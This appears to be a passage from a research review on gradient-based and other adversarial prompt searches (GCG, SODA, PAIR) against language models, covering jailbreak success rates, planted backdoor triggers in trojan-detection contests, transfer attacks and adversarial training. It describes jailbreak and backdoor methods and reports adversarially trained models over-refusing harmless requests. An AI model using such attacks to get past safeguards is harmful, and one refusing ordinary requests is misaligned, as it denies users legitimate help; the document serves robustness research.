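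Carlini and colleagues asked that future attacks at least pass their tests before anyone considers them reliable. No one seems to have published results for GCG on the brute-force cases, so we don't know whether it passes.

### Recovering an exact input

Any prompt and its output make a test case for model inversion, so it provides a large supply of problems with known solutions. Skapars and colleagues compared SODA, their relaxed search, with other methods on TinyStories-33M, the small model trained on children's stories. They used 10,000 random prompts, 1,000 of each length from one to ten tokens, and each search was given the prompt's length. The table shows how often each search recovered the whole prompt, either from the model's probabilities for the next token or from 25 tokens of output text. The middle column gives the share of individual tokens that the search put in the right place.

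| Search | Whole prompt, from probabilities | Single tokens, from probabilities | Whole prompt, from text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SODA | 79.5% | 83.8% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 30.6% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 17.7% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 29.1% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 15.9% | 1.6% |

PIA is an earlier method that optimizes input vectors and then tries real tokens at each position in turn.

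GCG used about 490,000 forward passes per prompt. Trying every one-token prompt takes only 50,257, and a tenth of the prompts had one token, so this procedure would have recovered 10% of the set. GCG and ARCA recovered barely more than that.

But recovering one particular prompt is harder than finding any prompt that works. In a separate test on prompts of up to three tokens, Skapars and colleagues gave SODA only the text of the output. When the output was a single token, 98% of the prompts that SODA reported as solutions were not the original. This share fell to 15% with 25 output tokens and to zero with 50. An attacker who wants a short reply can therefore use any of many prompts, not only the original, so GCG's 11.8% is a poor guide to how often it would fail to find any solution in an ordinary attack.

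Skapars and colleagues also ran SODA on larger models, with these rates of exact recovery by prompt length:

| Model | Vocabulary | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 (85M) | 50,257 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 50,257 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
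| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 99.9% | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 100.0% | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

The two GPT-2 models were about equally hard to invert, although one is almost 18 times as large as the other. Prompt length and vocabulary size seem to matter more. Because a solution always exists in these tests, every miss in the table is a search failure. A few extra tokens can therefore make a search that almost always succeeds fail almost every time, even if the model isn't robust.

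These rates could help in interpreting failures on new problems. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, so if it finds nothing, Skapars and colleagues conclude with 90% confidence that no four-token prompt produced the output. But the chance that a prompt exists depends on how likely it was before the search as well as on how often SODA misses real prompts. If a prompt was 90% likely to exist beforehand, it is still 47% likely to exist after the search fails. The calculation also assumes that the prompt resembles the random ones used to measure the 90% rate.

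### Planted triggers

Researchers can also guarantee a solution by training one into the model. For the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organizers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten secret triggers. Contestants knew all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the rest. An elicitation score measured how closely the model's output matched the target. A recall score measured how closely the contestants' prompts matched the planted triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, compare six searches on the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters:

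| Search | Elicitation | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal triggers (2019) | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The organizers had trained the models to resist PEZ and GCG, but the winning team elicited nearly every target with a better version of GCG's search. Someone who saw only GCG's score of 0.068 could easily have concluded that the training had worked.

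In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe changing the loss to give most weight to the target token with the lowest predicted probability. Tuning GCG's settings cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17. They also found that a search went much faster if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes reaching the new target in one to three iterations. Near those triggers, the linear estimate was evidently good enough to guide the search. But Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could elicit the targets, so gradients weren't essential.

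Nobody identified the planted triggers. The best recall was 0.167, which is within the range of 0.14 to 0.17 that random sentences resembling the known triggers would score through chance overlaps. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between elicitation and recall grows with model size, but this still needs testing.

Even a strong search can have low recall, because many of the planted triggers don't minimize the target loss. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers, it stayed at only about a third of them and moved from the others to prompts with a lower loss. Skapars and colleagues later recovered six of the contest's triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 steps. But they used the model's output probabilities after each trigger, which someone who knows only the target string doesn't have.

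#### Triggers in aligned models

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest to find triggers planted in aligned models. They trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, but manipulated a quarter of the training data so that each copy would comply if a secret string followed the request. Contestants looked for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that made the replies as harmful as possible. Another model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. Summed over the five copies, the average score was 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best three of the 12 entries reached −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

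A search could have scored at least as low as the planted triggers, but only two submitted strings, both for the same copy, scored lower than the planted one. The top two teams relied mainly on information that GCG doesn't use. They guessed that training had changed the embeddings of the trigger tokens most, so they compared embeddings across the five copies. For four of the copies, the winners narrowed the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62, and then tried random swaps. With 50 tokens and five positions, there are about 3 × 10⁸ possible strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. The runner-up found one planted trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. Rando and colleagues point out that someone checking a real model would rarely have several such copies to compare.

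Gradients also helped. A search that used them to shortlist 1,024 tokens found the string that beat a planted trigger by the widest margin, scoring −7.1 against the trigger's −5.2. The string shared no tokens with the trigger. The third-placed team combined an evolutionary search with GCG steps, and the GCG steps produced its largest improvements.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to about 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three gradient-based searches, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger, but they found other strings that overcame refusals. Hughes and colleagues also tested the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens one by one, each on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 conditions and was among the top three in 17. This comparison favours one-by-one testing, because the trigger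 was certain to be among the candidates and each condition required about 3.6 million replies.

Planting a trigger can also create unintended solutions. In one poisoned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median token other than the trigger made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. A search that finds one of these unintended solutions may have found a weakness that the original model did not have.

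## Whether aligned models are robust to token inputs

Unlike a test with a known solution, an ordinary aligned model may have no working prompt. A failed search could therefore mean either that no such prompt exists or that the search missed it. Researchers tend to call both cases robustness, but a better search could succeed only in the second.

### Three meanings of robustness

A robustness claim here covers one request, a fixed number and position of adjustable tokens, and a rule for judging replies. The strongest claim is that no sequence of tokens in those positions makes the model comply. This is token-space robustness for that request and length. A weaker claim is that sequences that make the model comply exist but are rare. The weakest is that they are common but hard to find.

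In a space of $10^{90}$ prompts, $10^{60}$ could work and random guessing would still almost certainly never find one, because only one prompt in $10^{30}$ would work. If one in a billion worked, random guessing would take about four months at the speed of Li and colleagues' GCG runs, and a search with even slightly useful guidance might take far less. Search time therefore depends both on how many prompts work and on how well the loss guides the search towards them.

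No number of failed prompts can prove the strongest claim for that request, though one success disproves it. If 256,000 random prompts all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 85,000 works, but there could still be $10^{85}$ working prompts. Schwinn and colleagues point out that attacks give only an upper bound on a model's robustness. A lower bound requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no allowed input changes the output by more than a stated amount. Most certification methods did not scale even to large image datasets, and certifying language models is harder.

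### The same search on different models

The strongest evidence for robustness comes from running the same search on different models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 500 steps of GCG succeeded on 99.5% of requests with Vicuna and Mistral but only 53.5% with Llama-2 and 44.5% with Llama-3. Poor gradients can't explain this gap, because the gradient ranked tokens about equally badly on all four models and, if anything, slightly better on Llama-3.

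That comparison of rankings gives little information about GCG's shortlist, but random swaps, which use no gradient, showed the same divide. The two Llama models probably have fewer working prompts, or prompts that are harder to reach from the usual starting point, either of which would be a real advantage for a defender.

Wang and colleagues' staged search found working prompts for almost every request they tested on Llama-2 and about three quarters of those they tested on Llama-3.

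How robust a model appears also depends on the attack. AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten prompts, succeeded on 53.5% of requests with Llama-2 but 17.0% with Llama-3. Llama-3 therefore looks much more robust than Llama-2 under AutoDAN, but slightly less robust under random swaps.

The type of safety training may partly explain the difference between models. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) compares models trained on preferences between replies with models that learned safety only by imitating good replies. Most GCG runs on the preference-trained models failed to find a good trigger, while the imitation-trained models were not robust. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, since Llama-2 had preference training and Vicuna learned from example conversations. But a trigger in this work is a single string meant to work on many requests, and failing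 to find one is weaker evidence of robustness than failing to find a separate string for each request.

### Model size

In some comparisons, GCG succeeds less often on larger models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, report success rates of 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-4o as the judge. They suggest that larger models have a more complex loss, but didn't measure this.

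Besides differing in size, these models come from three developers, and the largest one reasons before it answers. Each run also tested only 20,000 prompts, less than a tenth of the number in a standard GCG run. The rate on the largest model rose to 12.3% when the requests were for harmful code, so its low rate depends on the kind of request. Models of the same nominal size also differed widely in Li and colleagues' tests, where GCG's success rate was 47.7% on Qwen3-4B, 77.9% on the newer Qwen3.5-4B and 80.6% on Gemma-3-4B.

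In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters into classifiers and used GCG to try to change their correct answers. On film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to less than 20% on the largest. But on spam detection it rose with size over part of the range, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 classifiers were also mixed.

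The trend was consistent only for Qwen2.5 chat models with safety training, where each larger model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, resisted attacks better than the last. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from each safety example, in which case size would help mainly by making the training more effective.

They also found that attack success rose smoothly with the amount of computation used, both for ordinary classifiers and for ones trained to resist attacks. If many inputs had no working string, success should have leveled off below 100%. This suggests that many attacks failed because they used too little computation, although the attacks on the trained classifiers ran for at most 128 steps, and success could level off with more.

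### Reasoning before answering

Users can choose whether Qwen3.5-4B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues found that with reasoning on, GCG's success rate against the model fell from 77.9% to 30.5%. These rates average graded scores from two judges, so 30.5% could mean partial compliance with more than 30.5% of requests.

One possible explanation is that the model reconsiders the request while reasoning and then refuses. But Li and colleagues also changed the target when reasoning was on, putting the marker that ends the reasoning before the usual agreeable opening. The search therefore favored prompts that made the model skip its reasoning, which may be much harder than making it agree. It may also have missed prompts that would have led the model to comply after reasoning.

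A stronger search, with 40 adjustable tokens before the request instead of 20 after it, lowered the loss on this target from 0.733 to 0.487 but raised the success rate only from 30.5% to 37.4%. The gain in compliance was small either because reasoning protects the model or because the target is a poor one. Keeping reasoning on and scoring the final answer instead of a fixed opening could distinguish these explanations.

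### Transfer to commercial models

Outsiders can't run GCG on a closed-weight model, but they can optimize a prompt on an open-weight substitute and send it to the closed one. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-4B as the substitute and three commercial models from 2025 as the targets. GCG's prompts had attack success rates of 0.0% on GPT-5-mini, 4.1% on Gemini-3-flash and 16.0% on Claude Sonnet 4. Faster-GCG's rates were 0.6%, 5.6% and 21.5%, respectively.

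These low rates show that the commercial models withstood prompts made for another model, but not how many working prompts each target has. Suppose two models each had a million working prompts for a request but shared none of them. Both might be easy to attack directly, yet no prompt would transfer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find a suitable substitute model, and a model with four billion parameters may behave very differently from a large commercial one.

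Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish model-specific prompts, which exploit a peculiarity of one network, from data-specific prompts, which are text that a harmful reply would plausibly follow in ordinary language. Data-specific prompts may therefore work on many models trained on similar text. They generated prompts of both kinds against Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models. The data-specific prompts transferred much better than GCG's, so low transfer is partly due to how GCG searches.

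Results from closed systems are even harder to interpret. Schwinn and colleagues recall that some commercial models became resistant to the original GCG prompts soon after the prompts were published. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the developers had improved the model, added a filter or changed something else.

### Training on shifted embeddings

In adversarial training, developers try to make a model robust by attacking it and teaching it to refuse anyway. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) explains that running a token search for every training example takes a great deal of computation, so recent methods change the embeddings instead.

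Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start with a harmful request whose embeddings are $x$. Ten gradient steps find a shift $\delta$ that makes a harmful reply more probable, with the size of the shift limited to 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. The training then adjusts the model's weights to lower

$$-\log p(\text{refusal} \mid x+\delta) + \log p(\text{harmful reply} \mid x+\delta)$$

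It also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. An earlier method that ran GCG during training needed 2,565 forward passes per attack, while this one needs ten forward and ten backward passes.

This training made all five models Xhonneux and colleagues tested more robust to token prompts, even though token swaps move embeddings much further than these shifts do. With a variant of the method, Phi-3-Mini resisted every attack in their main tests, which covered 40 requests. Training Gemma on the same data without the shifts didn't improve its robustness, so the shifts were needed.

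Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under shifted embeddings and its loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points.

The theory is still limited to simple cases. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses simplified networks that learn linear regression from examples in their input. The bound on their error under attack tightens as training allows larger shifts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on short adversarial strings can protect against quadratically longer ones.

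Robustness gained by training against adversarial strings in one position may not extend to other positions. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against GCG strings at the end of the text. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack's success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%. In tests on spam detection, larger models were also fairly robust when the string came 90% of the way through the text, but no model was reliably robust when it came at the beginning.

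They also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. For a model of any given size, doubling the computation used in training increased the computation needed for an attack, but less than doubled it. Larger models took more computation to attack, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued.

#### Robustness to some prompts but not others

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues tested models against a wider range of attacks, using 100 requests. The table gives the attacks' success rates on Llama-3-8B. The last column shows how often the model complied with the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

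| Training | GCG | Random variations of the request | Natural-language prompts | Any attack tested | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Shifted embeddings | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Shifts and token attacks | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Shifts on more varied prompts | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

On the original model, random variations succeeded on 99% of requests and GCG on 39%, so working prompts existed for most of the requests where GCG failed. The two attacks search different sets of prompts, because random variations change the request and GCG adds tokens to it, but the model clearly wasn't robust to text in general. Repeatedly sampling replies to the unchanged request succeeded on 33% of requests.

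Training on shifted embeddings cut GCG's success from 39% to 4%. It also cut the success of random variations, which use no gradient, from 99% to 0%, so it must have made at least some kinds of working prompt much rarer. GCG's drop alone wouldn't show this, because the training could have made the gradient useless while leaving the working prompts in place. The drop for random variations is the best evidence in these tests for robustness that doesn't depend on the weakness of gradients.

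The natural-language prompts still succeeded on 88% of requests. A diffusion language model wrote them by filling in text that could plausibly come before a given reply. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues attribute this success to gaps in the training data, since earlier methods protect the area around each training request but include too few phrasings of it. When they used the diffusion model to add more varied requests to the training data, the success rate with any attack fell to 36%, and to 18% on Qwen2.5-14B. Increasing the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16 cut the natural-language attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

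Some of this robustness comes from refusing more often, even when requests are harmless. All three trained versions answered only about 46% of the harmless requests, down from 66%. A model that refused everything would satisfy even the strongest definition of robustness, so attack success rates mean little without a measure of usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues similarly found that the model trained with GCG refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked politely, and that its refusals of harmful requests also depended on the requests' grammatical form.

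### Rewriting requests without gradients

An attacker can also ask another language model to rewrite a request in plain language, see how the target responds and try again. PAIR, a method of this kind, uses neither gradients nor a target loss. Li and colleagues compared it with GCG on five models:

| Model | GCG | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 58.2% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.7% | 65.3% |
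| Gemma-3-4B | 80.6% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.9% | 47.0% |
| Average | 65.8% | 67.4% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR's success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than GCG's, so the model must have complied with plain-language versions of many requests on which GCG failed. GCG's failures are therefore poor evidence that the model is safe from text inputs. PAIR's higher success rate doesn't prove that GCG missed a working string of 20 tokens, because PAIR can rewrite the whole request at any length.

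Qwen3.5-4B is the clearest exception. It resisted PAIR much better than Llama-3.1-8B did but was more vulnerable to GCG. Its safety training may protect well against disguised requests but not against meaningless strings. In that case, ranking the two models on a single robustness scale would be misleading.

A failed rewriting attack may also reflect the attacker's limitations. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A capable model might therefore appear robust only because the evaluator attacked it with a weaker one.

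The string's length and position also affect the attack's success rate. For Qwen3-4B, Faster-GCG's success rate rose from 54.2% to 77.6% when Li and colleagues used 40 tokens instead of 20 and moved them from the end of the request to the beginning. The model and search method were the same, so the 54.2% was due to the limits on the string's length and position as well as the model's safety training.

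### Compliance in other words

GCG's target loss rewards only one opening, so the search can discard a prompt that would have made the model comply with a different opening. A prompt can also score well on this loss without making the model comply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes a prompt that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model completed the reply harmlessly after producing that opening.

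The remedy it proposes is to optimize the prompt $x$ for the expected score of the model's replies,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

where $y$ is a reply sampled from the model and $R(y)$ is a judge's score for how harmful it is. This objective gives credit for compliance in any wording. With the rest of GCG unchanged, it roughly doubled the success rate on Llama-3-8B and raised it from 2% to 50% on a version with an additional defence. At least on those models, the choice of target had caused many of the failures. But the new objective depends on the judge, so it also reintroduces the problem of unreliable judges.

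Target loss can also understate a model's robustness. In Li and colleagues' tests, GCG reached a lower loss on Llama-2-7B than on Gemma-3-4B (0.350 against 0.485), but it also succeeded less often (58.2% against 80.6%). Llama-2 may be better at returning to a refusal after an agreeable opening, a protection that target loss doesn't measure.

Wang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they weakened models for their staged search. Training a model to produce the target opening often taught it to repeat that sentence and little else, and their judge rejected these responses. They got better results by training on a broader set of harmful conversations.

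### Stronger attacks and simpler tests

Past evaluations of defences give reason to distrust low attack success rates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The earlier rates were low because the particular attacks used had struggled to find working prompts, even though such prompts existed.

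Nasr and colleagues think gradient-based prompt search is still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. They also argue that encryption can be secure even though a key exists, because finding it would take more computation than anyone has, whereas a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors offers no comparable protection. The difficulty of finding working prompts is therefore reassuring only if the search takes an extremely large amount of computation and better methods can't reduce it much.

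Schwinn and colleagues argue that the field needs simpler tests, because a low success rate can come from the choice of requests, the proxy the search optimizes, or the model that judges the replies. Models also have different rules, so a reply that counts as a failure for one may be intended behaviour for another.

One of their proposals, similar to the planted triggers, is to train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden, predetermined input. A program can check whether the key appears in the reply, so the test needs no judge. A designer could also make several inputs unlock the key, to see how the computation needed for the search falls as solutions become more common.

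Schwinn and colleagues also discuss objections to their proposal. Simple tests could widen the gap between research and real use, where an attacker may have to get past input filters, output filters and monitoring as well as the model. People rephrasing requests have also found weaknesses that automated searches missed, and a test with one hidden input would not expose these. Such a test could show whether a search algorithm is good enough for its failures to count as evidence of robustness. But a safety-trained model may have far more working prompts than a model with a single hidden input, so success on one would not predict success on the other.
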